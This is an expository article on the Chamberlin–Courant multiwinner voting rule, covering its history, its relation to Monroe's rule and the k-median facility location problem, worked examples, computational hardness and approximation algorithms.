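# The Chamberlin–Courant Committee Rule: Borda Scores, Representation and Facility Location

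## Choosing a committee from rankings

The Chamberlin–Courant rule, proposed by John Chamberlin and Paul Courant in 1983, is a voting rule for electing a committee of fixed size. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and her representative is the committee member she ranks highest. The higher she ranks her representative, the higher the score, and the rule elects the committee with the highest total score over all voters. The rule belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, but theorists also apply it outside ordinary elections, for example to choosing which films an airline should offer on its flights.

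Committees serve different purposes, and a rule that suits one purpose can be a poor choice for another. In the survey chapter *Multiwinner Voting*, Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2017) distinguish three purposes. A panel that shortlists job applicants wants the best individuals, so two nearly identical applicants should both go through or both stay out. An airline choosing in-flight films wants every passenger to find one she likes, so a second film much like the first adds little. A parliament should reflect the electorate in proportion, with each member representing a roughly equal share of the voters. Of these three problems, the Chamberlin–Courant rule fits the airline's most directly.

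### Ballots, scores and the rule

An election has m candidates, n voters and k seats. Each voter ranks all m candidates from best to worst, without ties. This is a lot to ask when the list is long, and Faliszewski and colleagues admit that no real passenger has an opinion about every film. But voters only have to compare candidates, without putting a number on how much better one is than another.

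Under Borda scoring with m candidates, a voter gives m − p points to the candidate in position p on their ballot, so with four candidates the positions are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. A candidate's Borda total is the sum of these points over all ballots. In single-winner elections, the ordinary Borda rule elects the candidate with the highest total. Each step up a ballot is worth one point, regardless of how strongly the voter prefers one candidate to the next.

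For a committee W and a voter v, let p(v, W) be the position on v's ballot of the member of W whom she ranks highest. That member is her representative, and her satisfaction is the Borda score she gives that member, m − p(v, W). The Chamberlin–Courant rule elects the committee of k candidates with the largest total satisfaction:

S(W) = Σ [m − p(v, W)], summed over all n voters.

A voter's satisfaction with a committee depends only on the member she ranks highest, who represents her. One member may represent any number of voters. If several committees tie for the largest total satisfaction, all of them win and a tie-breaking method has to pick one.

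The same rule has a second form, which counts what voters lose instead of what they gain. A voter's rank cost is p(v, W) − 1, the number of candidates she ranks above her representative. A first choice costs 0 and a last choice costs m − 1. In this form the rule elects the committee with the smallest total rank cost:

C(W) = Σ [p(v, W) − 1], again summed over all n voters.

Chamberlin and Courant themselves used this scale of 0, 1, …, m − 1, according to *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* (2015), where it goes by the name of Borda misrepresentation. The two forms always elect the same committees. Each voter's satisfaction and rank cost add up to m − 1, so for every committee

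S(W) + C(W) = n(m − 1).

The right-hand side is the same for every committee, so the committee with the largest satisfaction S also has the smallest rank cost C.

Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, write the second form slightly differently, counting a first choice as 1 and averaging over voters instead of summing. Neither change affects the order of the committees. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) defines the rule more broadly, for any list of points per position, and adds an egalitarian variant in which a committee's score is that of its least satisfied voter. Here, the name without a qualifier refers to the original rule, which sums Borda scores.

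### An election with four voters

Suppose four voters fill two seats from the candidates a, b, c and d.

| Voter | First (3 points) | Second (2) | Third (1) | Fourth (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | a | c | d | b |
| v2 | a | c | b | d |
| v3 | b | c | a | d |
| v4 | b | c | d | a |

The Borda totals are 7 for a, 7 for b, 8 for c and 2 for d. Every voter ranks c second, which is enough to give it the highest total. For each of the six possible committees, the next table gives each voter's satisfaction, the two totals that the Chamberlin–Courant rule can use, and the sum of the two members' Borda totals.

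| Committee | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | Total satisfaction | Total rank cost | Members' Borda totals, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| a, c | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| b, c | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| a, d | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| b, d | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| c, d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

The rule elects {a, b}. Candidate a represents v1 and v2, who rank a first, and candidate b represents v3 and v4, who rank b first. Voter v1 ranks b last and v4 ranks a last, but this doesn't affect the result because the rule counts only how each voter ranks her own representative.

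When there is only one seat, its holder represents every voter, so total satisfaction equals that member's Borda total and the Chamberlin–Courant rule gives the same result as the Borda rule. Candidate c wins with 8, but loses its place when a second seat is added. The rule therefore violates committee monotonicity, the property that enlarging a committee never removes a member already elected.

The natural comparison is with k-Borda, which elects the k candidates with the highest Borda totals. Here it elects c and either a or b, who tie for second place. Both rules use the same ballots and points, but k-Borda counts the points of every committee member, whereas the Chamberlin–Courant rule counts only those of the highest-ranked member on each ballot. For example, v1's ballot gives {a, c} five points and {a, b} three under k-Borda. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, it gives each committee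 three, because a is v1's representative in both.

The two rules can choose different committees even when a and b do not tie. Faliszewski and colleagues give an example with six voters, five candidates and two seats in which k-Borda elects {b, c} and the Chamberlin–Courant rule elects {a, c}. Candidate b has the highest Borda total, 17, against 14 for c and 11 for a. But only one voter ranks b first, and the other five rank b second or third. The committee {a, c} has a total satisfaction of 21, with each member representing three voters, while {b, c} has 19.

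Which result is better depends on what the committee is for. Suppose the four voters of the first example are drawing up a shortlist of two, from which somebody else will hire one person. Leaving out c, the candidate with the broadest support, is then hard to defend. But if they are choosing two films for a flight on which each of them will watch one, {a, b} is clearly right, because nobody would watch c if a and b were both available.

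### Placing facilities in a town

Planners face the same tension when they decide where to put fire stations or clinics. Faliszewski and colleagues observe that the city centre may be the best site for a single fire station, but nobody would put all the stations there. For example, six households live along a straight road, at kilometres 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, and the council can build clinics at kilometres 1, 5 and 9. If it can afford only one, the central site is best because the households' distances to it total 24 kilometres, compared with 26 for either of the other sites. If it can afford two, kilometres 1 and 9 are best, with a total distance of 4 kilometres. Keeping the central clinic and adding one of the others would give a total of 14.

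This is an instance of the k-median problem. Byrka, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Randomized Rounding for k-Median in General and Euclidean Metrics*, state it with a set of clients (the households), a set of facilities that one may open (the clinic sites), a distance between each client and each facility, and a number k. The task is to open a set O of at most k facilities so that the total distance from clients to their nearest open facility is as small as possible:

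cost(O) = Σ d(j, O), summed over all clients j,

where d(j, O) is the distance from j to the nearest facility in O. It makes no difference whether the problem allows "at most k" facilities or demands exactly k, as long as there are k sites to choose from, since an extra facility never makes any client's journey longer.

The k-median problem belongs to a wider family called facility location, but lacks two features common in that family. One is an opening cost. *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I* (Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes, alongside k-median, a version that does not limit the number of facilities but adds a fixed charge f to the total for each one. The calculation then determines how many to open. If each clinic costs the equivalent of 10 kilometres, two clinics are best, with a total of 4 + 20 = 24, against 34 for either one or three. If each costs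 the equivalent of 25 kilometres, one clinic is best, with a total of 49 against 54 for two.

The other feature is capacity, a limit on how many clients a facility can serve. If each clinic in the town could take only two households, the council would need all three clinics, and the households at kilometres 2 and 8 would have to travel to the centre, making the total 8. In the k-median problem, every client uses the nearest open facility, however crowded it is.

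Munagala and colleagues call the rule an ordinal version of k-median because voters correspond to clients, candidates to sites, and rank cost to distance.

Most work on k-median assumes that distances are metric, which means they obey the triangle inequality, so no detour is shorter than the direct route. Road distances in kilometres are metric, but bus fares may not be, since a direct ticket may cost 9 while two tickets with a change on the way cost 3 each. Under the triangle inequality, if two households both live within a kilometre of the same clinic, they live within two kilometres of each other, and their distances to any other clinic differ by at most two kilometres. Without it, two clients who are both close to one site could each be any distance from another.

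### Exact and approximate answers

Six committees are easy to check by hand, but with 100 candidates and 10 seats there are about 17 trillion. Although a computer can score each one almost instantly, no known method cuts the search down to a manageable size in every election. Finding a winning committee is NP-hard, as is the k-median problem.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* states the election as a yes-or-no question: given the ballots, the committee size and a number B, is there a committee whose score is at least B? If the answer is yes, such a committee is the evidence, and anyone can check its score in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time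 method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists.

An NP-hard problem does not necessarily take exponential time. The best-known NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Until October 2026 researchers widely assumed that its running time must grow exponentially with the number of variables, but this turned out to be false. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new method for 3-SAT does not run in polynomial time and brings no improvement for NP problems in general. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. Faliszewski and colleagues mention that researchers routinely compute the results of several NP-hard voting rules for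 elections with 200 candidates and 200 voters.

When finding the best committee, or the best set of clinics, is impractical, one can settle for one that is provably not much worse. The approximation ratio measures how much worse it can be. For problems that minimise a value, *A (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric k-Median* (Cohen-Addad, Grandoni and colleagues, 2025) defines the ratio as a factor α such that, on every input, the method's result is at most α times the lowest possible value. In the town with six households, a method that kept the central clinic and added one other would give a value of 14 where 4 was possible, so its ratio is at least 3.5. For problems that maximise a value, the ratio is a fraction of the best possible value, so a ratio of 0.9 means the method always achieves at least 90% of it.

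For metric k-median, there is almost no room left to improve the approximation ratio. Cohen-Addad and colleagues trace the best ratio from 6.667 in 1999 down to 2.613, then lower it to 2 + ε, where ε is any positive number. In October 2026, Buhai and colleagues reached 1.95, and OpenAI proved a ratio of 1 + 2/e + ε, or about 1.736. This matches the limit from a 2002 proof, cited by Byrka and colleagues, that doing better than 1 + 2/e is NP-hard.

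None of these guarantees holds without the triangle inequality. *An improved approximation algorithm for k-Median* (2025) studies the non-metric problem, which contains set cover as a special case. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether k sets from a given list together contain every element. To turn it into a k-median problem, let the elements be clients and the sets be facilities, with distance 0 between an element and a set that contains it, and 1 otherwise. A total cost of 0 is possible exactly when k sets cover every element. Any multiple of 0 is 0, so a method with a finite approximation ratio would have to find a cover whenever one exists, which is NP-hard. Metric distances rule out this construction, because clients at distance 0 from the same facility must be at the same location.

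The two forms of the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which until now have been interchangeable, also differ under approximation. In the four-voter election, the committee {a, c} has a total satisfaction of 10, which is 83% of the best possible 12. Its total rank cost is 2, but the best possible is 0, so its cost is not within any finite factor of the best. If a first choice counts as 1 instead of 0, the same two committees cost 6 and 4, and the factor is 1.5. Munagala and colleagues deliberately count from 1, which makes their task harder because their proof that no fast method can come close to the best committee then cannot rely on a best cost of zero.

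## 1983 to 1998: A representative for every voter, and the demand for equal constituencies

The Chamberlin–Courant rule began as one half of a proposal for parliaments. The other half, which most later work leaves out, concerns how the elected members should vote. Social choice theorists had written very little about representation when Chamberlin and Courant (1983), in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, took up a problem from Thomas Gilpin. In 1844, Gilpin had asked whether an assembly could represent all the interests of a community in its deliberations and still leave the majority in control of its decisions. Hinz (2022), in *Proportional representation*, reconstructs Chamberlin and Courant's answer step by step.

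Two examples from Kacprzyk and Nurmi (2006), in *Political Representation*, show that either half of Gilpin's problem is easy to solve alone. Suppose every voter has k votes to give to k different candidates, and the k candidates with the most votes win. Any group with more than half the voters can then fill every seat. The majority controls the decisions, but nearly half of the electorate may have no representative. In 1967, Gordon Tullock suggested a nearly opposite system in which each voter names one candidate, everyone with at least one vote gets a seat, and members cast as many votes in the assembly as they received in the election. Every opinion that has a candidate is heard, but the assembly has no fixed size and could be enormous. Chamberlin and Courant's proposal keeps members' votes unequal, as in Tullock's system, but fixes the number of seats.

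### A voice in the debate

Chamberlin and Courant take direct democracy as their ideal. At an ideal meeting of citizens, anyone may speak, but people stay quiet if someone else has already expressed their view. Each view therefore needs to be explained properly only once, and the number of people who hold it matters only when the meeting votes. Chamberlin and Courant apply the same division to an elected assembly, where the election should give every voter a voice and voting in the assembly should account for how many people hold each view.

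Chamberlin and Courant give two more reasons why an assembly should air every view, even if it could copy the electorate's decisions without doing so. The first comes from Sterne, a nineteenth-century writer on representative government, who held that sovereign individuals must be present at every stage of the political process, in person or through somebody else. On this view, a decision loses legitimacy if the debate before it left some opinions out. The second is that members learn from the debate and may change their minds before they vote, so deliberating and deciding are hard to separate.

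A good representative therefore has three tasks. She presents the voter's opinions to the assembly, responds to other people's arguments much as the voter would, and votes as the voter would have voted. Kacprzyk and Nurmi point out that nobody does all of this perfectly, and that one can judge how well a member did it only after her term has ended. An election needs a measure of representation beforehand, so Chamberlin and Courant use each voter's ranking of the candidates and assume that the higher a voter ranks a candidate, the better that candidate represents the voter.

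### From candidates to committees

One could ask a voter how well a whole committee represents her, or how well her own representative on it does. Chamberlin and Courant choose the second question, because the first would let the majority pick the entire assembly. An example from Hinz shows the difference. There are 1,000 voters, three candidates and two seats:

- 220 voters rank a first, b second and c third.
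- 780 voters rank b first, c second and a third.

If voters ranked whole committees, the 780 would probably put {b, c} first, since b and c are their two favourites. That committee would then win any majority vote against another, leaving the 220 voters whose first choice is a without a representative.

Chamberlin and Courant still need a ranking of committees for each voter, which they derive from her ranking of candidates. Their *representation axiom* states that a committee W is more representative for a voter than a committee W′ if and only if W has a member who represents her better than any member of W′ does. Only the member she ranks highest counts, so two committees that share that member tie. For the 220 voters, {a, b} and {a, c} tie and both are better than {b, c}. For the 780, {a, b} and {b, c} tie and both are better than {a, c}.

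This removes the second favourite from the comparison. The 780 voters may well like c, but c would only repeat what b would already say, which adds nothing by the standard of the citizens' meeting.

In this election the axiom is enough to find the winner, because no voter considers any committee more representative than {a, b}. Usually, though, no committee gives every voter her first choice. All voters have an equal claim to the best possible representative, and Chamberlin and Courant want the committee that best satisfies these claims overall. They measure this by adding up the Borda scores that voters give their representatives.

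| Committee | Representative of the 220 | Representative of the 780 | Total satisfaction | Total rank cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a (2 points) | b (2 points) | 2,000 | 0 |
| b, c | b (1 point) | b (2 points) | 1,780 | 220 |
| a, c | a (2 points) | c (1 point) | 1,220 | 780 |

Hinz gives a last place 1 point instead of 0, so her totals are 1,000 higher, but the order is the same.

### Why every step counts the same

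The step from claims to Borda scores is the weakest part of the argument. Adding the scores treats the drop from a first choice to a second as being as bad as the drop from a ninth to a tenth. Ballots do not show how large these drops are, so treating them as equal is an assumption, though it avoids adding differences that the ballots do not support. Suppose two committees are alike except that one gives ten voters their second choice instead of their first, and the other gives a single voter her eleventh choice instead of her first. The committees tie, but many people would prefer the one that spreads the loss.

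Chamberlin and Courant offer another interpretation of the sum, which Kacprzyk and Nurmi explain. A voter has one objection to a committee for each candidate outside it who would represent her better than any member does, so the number of her objections equals her rank cost. The rule elects the committee with the fewest objections. In the example, {a, b} receives none, {b, c} receives 220, all to the absence of a, and {a, c} receives 780.

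This reading counts every objection once, whoever makes it, without assuming that ranks measure satisfaction. The voter represented by her eleventh choice could fairly reply that her ten objections together are worse than single objections from ten people. Kacprzyk and Nurmi describe maximising a total as utilitarian. They call the egalitarian variant, which depends only on the least satisfied voter, "Rawlsian" after the philosopher John Rawls. The ideal of direct democracy gives no obvious reason to prefer either one.

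Kacprzyk and Nurmi also count by levels. They add the number of voters whose first choice is on the committee to the number who have one of their first two choices on it, and so on down the ballot. The count equals total satisfaction if it continues to position m − 1. For {b, c} it is 780 + 1,000 = 1,780. In this count, the rule gives as much weight to electing one of a voter's top nine candidates as to electing her first choice.

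Chamberlin and Courant also proved that their rule satisfies four axioms, or formal conditions one might demand of any voting rule. Pairwise majority decision, which compares two options at a time, and the ordinary Borda rule also satisfy all four. The proof therefore shows that the new rule meets the same conditions as two established rules, but the argument about representation, not the axioms, distinguishes it from them.

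### Unequal votes in the assembly

The committee {a, b} gives both groups of voters a speaker in debate, but if each member had one vote, a could block every measure that b supports, although b represents more than three times as many people. Chamberlin and Courant therefore give each member one vote for each voter she represents. Here a casts 220 votes and b casts 780, so b wins whenever they disagree. This weighting is their answer to the second half of Gilpin's problem.

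A voter may agree with one candidate about taxes and with another about schools, but the proposal allows her only one representative. Hinz agrees that a voter should have as good a representative as possible, but doubts that a single person can speak for all of her interests. She thinks parties might do this better, and Chamberlin and Courant also suggest applying the rule to parties. This makes the ballot more practical. Voters have to rank every candidate, which restricts the original version to fairly small districts, but they could reasonably be asked to rank six or eight parties even in a national election. The weights also look more familiar when a and b are parties, since one would expect a party-list system to give them something like 22% and 78% of the seats.

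Another complaint is that 220 voters get as much of a voice as 780. Hinz calculates that exactly proportional shares of the two seats would be 0.44 for the smaller group and 1.56 for the larger. The Webster method, which rounds such shares to the nearest whole number, would give the larger group both seats. So would the philosopher Michael Dummett's condition on solid coalitions, which are groups of voters who all rank the same set of candidates above all others. Chamberlin and Courant can accept the calculation and deny that it matters, because they do not want speaking time to be proportional. This reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a group's size should count in the debate as well, perhaps because a lone speaker is easy to ignore.

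Weighted votes also have difficulties. With 780 of the 1,000 votes, b decides every question, and a can only try to persuade her. If the 780 voters all agree with b, this is majority rule. But as Kacprzyk and Nurmi stress, a member's weight can be a poor guide to her influence. If three members have weights of 499, 499 and 2, any two of them form a majority, so the member who represents two voters has as much power as either of the others. If the weights are 510, 400 and 90, the first member decides every question and the other two have no power, although together they represent 490 people.

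The assembly can also overrule a majority of the electorate. Suppose all 220 of a's voters and 300 of b's support a bill, while b's other 480 voters oppose it. In a referendum, the bill would pass by 520 votes to 480. In the assembly, both members vote as most of their voters wish, so a votes for the bill and b votes against it. It fails by 780 to 220 because b's weight of 780 includes the 300 voters who disagree with her.

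Weighted voting does not make this inevitable. In *On the Possibility of Faithfully Representative Committees* (1986), Feld and Grofman call a committee faithful if its weighted votes agree with the majority of society on every pair of alternatives, and by the same margin. They show that a society of any size can have a relatively small committee of this kind. A geometrical argument with three alternatives makes the result plausible. There are three pairs, so three margins describe society's majority preferences. Each voter's ranking also amounts to three numbers, +1 or −1 for each pair, and society's margins are the average of all the voters' numbers. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in three-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most four of them. Four voters with suitable weights can therefore reproduce all three margins, however large the society is.

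But somebody has to choose the members and weights for this purpose, knowing what the electorate thinks about the alternatives. Chamberlin and Courant choose members from rankings of candidates and weight each member by the number of voters that member represents, which does not ensure that the committee is faithful. This is a serious gap because the weights are meant to let the majority prevail.

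A more recent proposal adjusts the weights. Soh Voutsa (2020), in *Approval Voting & Majority Judgment in Weighted Representative Democracy*, traces the idea of weighting members by the number of their voters back to Sterne in 1871, and then presents a correction from earlier joint work with Marcus Pivato. If a member has N supporters, each of whom agrees with her on a question with average probability q, her weight becomes

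(2q − 1) × N.

This is the number of supporters expected to agree with her, qN, minus the number expected to disagree, (1 − q)N. On the disputed bill, b agrees with 480 of her 780 voters, so q is about 0.615 and her weight should be 480 − 300 = 180. All of a's voters agree with her, so her weight stays at 220. The bill now passes by 220 to 180, the same margin of 40 as in the referendum.

Nobody can reset the weights for every bill, so Pivato and Soh Voutsa use each member's average rate of agreement over many future questions. They prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, the probability that the assembly agrees with a referendum approaches 1 as the electorate grows. The proof assumes that near-ties are very unlikely in large electorates and that, on any one question, a member's supporters agree or disagree with her independently of one another. The second assumption implies that, in a large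 electorate, almost the same share of a member's supporters agrees with her on every question. This rules out issues on which a whole faction of them turns against her, but such issues are common because supporters read the same newspapers and belong to the same unions and churches. Voters in this system also pick their representatives directly from the most popular candidates, so the theorem supports a way of weighting votes, not the Chamberlin–Courant election itself.

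*Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2021) reports that weighting committee members by the number of their followers brings the committee's decisions closer to those of the electorate when there are only a few issues to decide.

### Monroe's equal constituencies

Few parliaments would agree to give one member 780 votes and another 220. In *Fully Proportional Representation*, Monroe (1995) kept the use of whole rankings and criticised existing electoral systems for relying solely or mainly on first preferences. But Monroe's rule requires each member of the assembly to represent the same number of voters, so members' votes need no weights.

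For a committee W, the Monroe rule divides the voters into k constituencies of equal size and assigns one member to each. Write f(v) for the member assigned to voter v, and p(v, f(v)) for that member's position on v's ballot. Among all divisions into equal constituencies, the rule uses the one with the smallest total rank cost,

Σ [p(v, f(v)) − 1], summed over all n voters,

and it elects the committee for which this smallest total is lowest. If the number of voters is not a multiple of k, the constituencies cannot be exactly equal. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar (2008), in *On the complexity of achieving proportional representation*, require only that each member have at least n/k voters, rounded down. With 11 voters and three seats, this permits constituencies of 5, 3 and 3 as well as 4, 4 and 3.

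In the four-voter election of the previous section, both rules elect {a, b}, because a and b are each the first choice of two voters. Both also elect {a, b} when 220 voters rank a b c and 780 rank b c a, although the Monroe rule has to assign some of the voters who rank b first to a. The rules elect different committees when the split is 100 to 900.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule still elects {a, b}, since everyone gets her first choice and the total misrepresentation is 0. It would do so even if a had only one supporter. Under the Monroe rule, a must represent 500 voters. Her 100 supporters add nothing to the total, but the other 400 voters must come from the group that ranks her last, and each adds 2, so the total for {a, b} is 800. For {b, c}, b can represent the 100 voters who rank her second, each adding 1, and 400 voters who rank her first. The remaining 500 voters go to c, their second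 choice, and each adds 1. The total is 600, so {b, c} wins.

| Committee | Chamberlin–Courant, 220/780 | Monroe, 220/780 | Chamberlin–Courant, 100/900 | Monroe, 100/900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0 | 560 | 0 | 800 |
| b, c | 220 | 720 | 100 | 600 |
| a, c | 780 | 1,060 | 900 | 1,300 |

When x voters rank a b c, with x at most 500, the total misrepresentation under Monroe's rule is 1,000 − 2x for {a, b} and 500 + x for {b, c}. The two totals are equal when x is a sixth of the 1,000 voters, so a keeps her seat with 167 supporters and loses it with 166.

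Whether {b, c} is an improvement depends largely on how the assembly votes. If every member has one vote, {a, b} lets the representative of 100 people block the representative of 900, and {b, c} avoids this. If the assembly can weight votes, {a, b} gives every voter her first choice and b still outvotes a by 900 to 100, whereas {b, c} leaves out the only view that differs from the majority's. The Monroe assignment is also a little artificial, because it counts c as the representative of 500 people even though all 1,000 voters rank b above c. In Chamberlin and Courant's sense, b represents them all and c would have a weight of zero.

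In *Between Proportionality and Diversity* (2018), Faliszewski and Talmon describe a compromise between the two rules. They treat the groups of voters under both rules as virtual districts and allow the largest to be at most X times the size of the smallest. Setting X to 1 gives the Monroe rule, and removing the limit gives the Chamberlin–Courant rule. In the 100/900 election, {b, c} still wins when one district may be up to twice the size of the other, with a total misrepresentation of 434 against 468 for {a, b}. When it may be up to three times the size, {a, b} wins with 300 against 350 for {b, c}.

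Most later research treats the Chamberlin–Courant rule only as a way of choosing a committee and ignores the weights, though Skowron (2015) advises such a committee to account for the unequal numbers of voters its members represent, for instance by weighted voting. Monroe had reservations about the "pure" scheme, which he expected to have several undesirable features when real voters used it. He discussed modifications, including approval ballots, on which a voter's cost is 0 for a member she approves of and 1 for any other.

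### Finding the committee

Scoring a committee is simple under the Chamberlin–Courant rule because each voter's representative can be read off her ballot. It is harder under the Monroe rule, since moving one voter to a different constituency may require moving another. Monroe suggested first assigning every voter to her highest-ranked committee member, then shifting voters out of the constituencies that are too large, beginning with those who lose least by moving. Kacprzyk and Nurmi call the procedure extremely tedious for large elections and note that the order of the transfers is ambiguous.

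With three or more members, the procedure may not even end. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three voters and three members, where every voter's misrepresentation is 1 under the first member and 0 under the other two, as can happen with approval ballots. Suppose the second member starts with two voters and the third with one. The second has one too many, so a voter moves to the third, because that adds no misrepresentation and a move to the first would add 1. Now the third has one too many, and the voter moves back to the second for the same reason. This repeats forever, and the first member never receives a voter.

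Potthoff and Brams (1998), in *Proportional Representation*, replaced this procedure with an integer program. Such a program describes a problem by variables that can take only whole-number values, a sum to minimise, and a list of linear constraints, meaning equations or inequalities in which variables are only added and multiplied by fixed numbers. General-purpose software can then search for the best solution. Kacprzyk and Nurmi set out the version for Monroe's rule, which has two kinds of variables:

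- xᵢ is 1 if candidate i wins a seat and 0 if not.
- xᵢⱼ is 1 if candidate i is assigned to voter j and 0 if not.

Let μᵢⱼ be the rank cost of candidate i for voter j, which is known from the ballots. The program minimises

Σ μᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, summed over all candidates i and all voters j,

subject to three constraints:

1. Σ xᵢ = k, summed over all candidates.
2. Σ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every voter j, summed over all candidates.
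3. Σ xᵢⱼ = (n/k) xᵢ for every candidate i, summed over all voters.

The first constraint fills exactly k seats, and the second assigns each voter to exactly one member. The third gives each winning candidate (xᵢ = 1) exactly n/k voters and each losing candidate (xᵢ = 0) none. When n/k is not a whole number, no winner can meet the third constraint, so it must instead allow each winner n/k voters, rounded up or down.

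For the Chamberlin–Courant rule, the third constraint becomes

Σ xᵢⱼ ≤ n xᵢ for every candidate i.

A winning candidate may now represent any number of voters up to n, and a losing candidate still represents none. Minimising the objective function then assigns each voter to the member she ranks highest. Removing the first constraint as well lifts the limit on the number of seats, so every voter can have her first choice, as in Tullock's assembly. Potthoff and Brams cover all three proposals with the same method.

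Replacing the 1 in the program's second constraint with a larger number h gives every voter h representatives, which is another answer to the complaint that one person cannot speak for all of a voter's interests. But this weakens the protection of minorities. When h equals k, the result is k-Borda. With the 220/780 split, k-Borda elects b with 1,780 points and c with 780, so a loses her seat and the majority chooses the whole assembly.

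The example with 1,000 voters and three candidates needs 3 + 3,000 variables, which is a small problem for modern software. An election with 100 candidates and 10,000 voters needs more than a million. Potthoff and Brams also formulated a program for large electorates, but Procaccia and colleagues write that it is still "of gargantuan size" when there are many candidates.

Procaccia and colleagues therefore separate the choice of a committee from the division of voters among its members, and show that the division is a transportation problem. In a transportation problem, goods are shipped from several sources to several destinations, each route has a cost per unit, and the task is to meet every destination's demand at the lowest total cost. Here each voter is a source with one unit to send, and each member is a destination that needs n/k units, rounded down. The cost of sending voter j's unit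 to member i is μᵢⱼ. Any voters left over after the rounding go to an extra destination, where each voter's cost is the same as for her highest-ranked member. With 1,001 voters and two seats, each member needs 500 units and the extra destination needs one.

Standard methods solve this in polynomial time, even though no voter can be divided between two members. In the case where Monroe's transfers go round in a circle, each of the three members needs one voter. One voter has to go to the first member and the other two go to the second and third, for a total cost of 1.

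## 2007 to 2011: The rule recognised as facility location with rank distances

Besides finding a transportation problem inside Monroe's rule, Procaccia and colleagues briefly connect the Chamberlin–Courant rule with the k-median problem. Candidates are the sites where facilities could open, voters are the users, and a voter's misrepresentation by a candidate is the distance between them. Procaccia and colleagues call the connection "self-evident" and do not prove it, but the proof takes only a few lines.

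Let the distance d(v, c) between voter v and candidate c be the position of c on v's ballot minus one. If facilities open at the members of a committee W, the one nearest to v is the member she ranks highest, at distance p(v, W) − 1. Adding up over all voters gives

cost(W) = Σ d(v, W) = Σ [p(v, W) − 1] = C(W).

Every committee therefore has the same cost in both problems, and the same committees win. For the four-voter election, the distances are as follows.

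| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| v2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| v3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| v4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The reverse conversion, from k-median to elections, requires more freedom in the costs. Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2013), in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*, allow a voter's costs to be any non-negative numbers, as long as no candidate has a higher cost than one she ranks lower. Any k-median problem then becomes an election in which clients rank sites by distance and the distances are the costs. In this general form, the rule and the k-median problem are identical. With Borda scores, the rule covers only those k-median problems in which each client's distances are 0, 1, …, m − 1 in some order. A proof that k-median is hard in general therefore does not settle whether the Borda version is hard.

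### Opening costs and capacities

The rule corresponds to facility location with exactly k facilities, no opening costs and no capacities. With an opening cost f for each seat, the votes would also determine the number of seats. In the four-voter election, the best single member is c, with a rank cost of 4, and the best pair is {a, b}, with a rank cost of 0, so two seats are better than one exactly when f is below 4. Chamberlin and Courant mention such a trade-off between representation and committee size as an interesting possibility. But Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Budgeted Social Choice*, point out that it is not well defined unless the scores stand for something like profit, and ballots contain no information about how many places in the ranking a seat is worth.

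Limiting how many voters each facility can serve leads to Monroe's rule. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2013), in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation*, treat candidates as resources that several voters can share. The result is the Chamberlin–Courant rule if each resource has room for every voter, and Monroe's rule if all have the same limited capacity. When n is a multiple of k, a capacity of n/k makes the constituencies equal, because the k facilities then have exactly n places, all of which must be filled. Otherwise a capacity alone is not quite enough. With seven voters and three seats, a capacity of three would permit constituencies of 3, 3 and 1, but Monroe's rule requires at least two voters in each.

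Potthoff and Brams's version with several representatives per voter also has a counterpart in facility location, the fault-tolerant k-median problem. Each client is connected to several facilities in case one breaks down, and the distances to them are summed. *Proportional Approval Voting, Harmonic k-median, and Negative Association* (Byrka, Skowron and Sornat, 2017) treats this problem, k-median and several election rules as one family, whose members differ only in the weights they give to a client's nearest facility, second nearest and so on. The Chamberlin–Courant rule gives weight 1 to the nearest facility and 0 to all others.

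### A detour shorter than the direct route

Rank distances are not metric. In the table, v1 is at distance 3 from b, but the route from v1 through a and v2 to b has length only 0 + 0 + 2 = 2.

Rank distances cannot be metric if two voters share a first choice but submit different ballots. This always happens in an election with more different ballots than candidates, because at least two of those ballots must share a first choice.

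Counting a first choice as 1 instead of 0 repairs the example, since the direct route then has length 4 and the detour 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. But this change does not work in general with five or more candidates. Suppose two voters rank a first, and one ranks b second while the other ranks b last. The voter who ranks b last is at distance m from b, but the detour through a and the other voter has length 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

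### Adding a constant to every distance

Adding a larger constant, (m − 1)/2, to every rank distance always works. Each distance then lies between (m − 1)/2 and 3(m − 1)/2. A detour from a voter to a candidate that alternates between candidates and voters has at least three legs, so it is at least 3(m − 1)/2 long, and no direct route is longer than that. Setting the distance between any two voters, and between any two candidates, to m − 1 completes the metric. This creates no shortcuts either, because a route from a voter to a candidate that uses one of these new distances is at least (m − 1) + (m − 1)/2 = 3(m − 1)/2 long.

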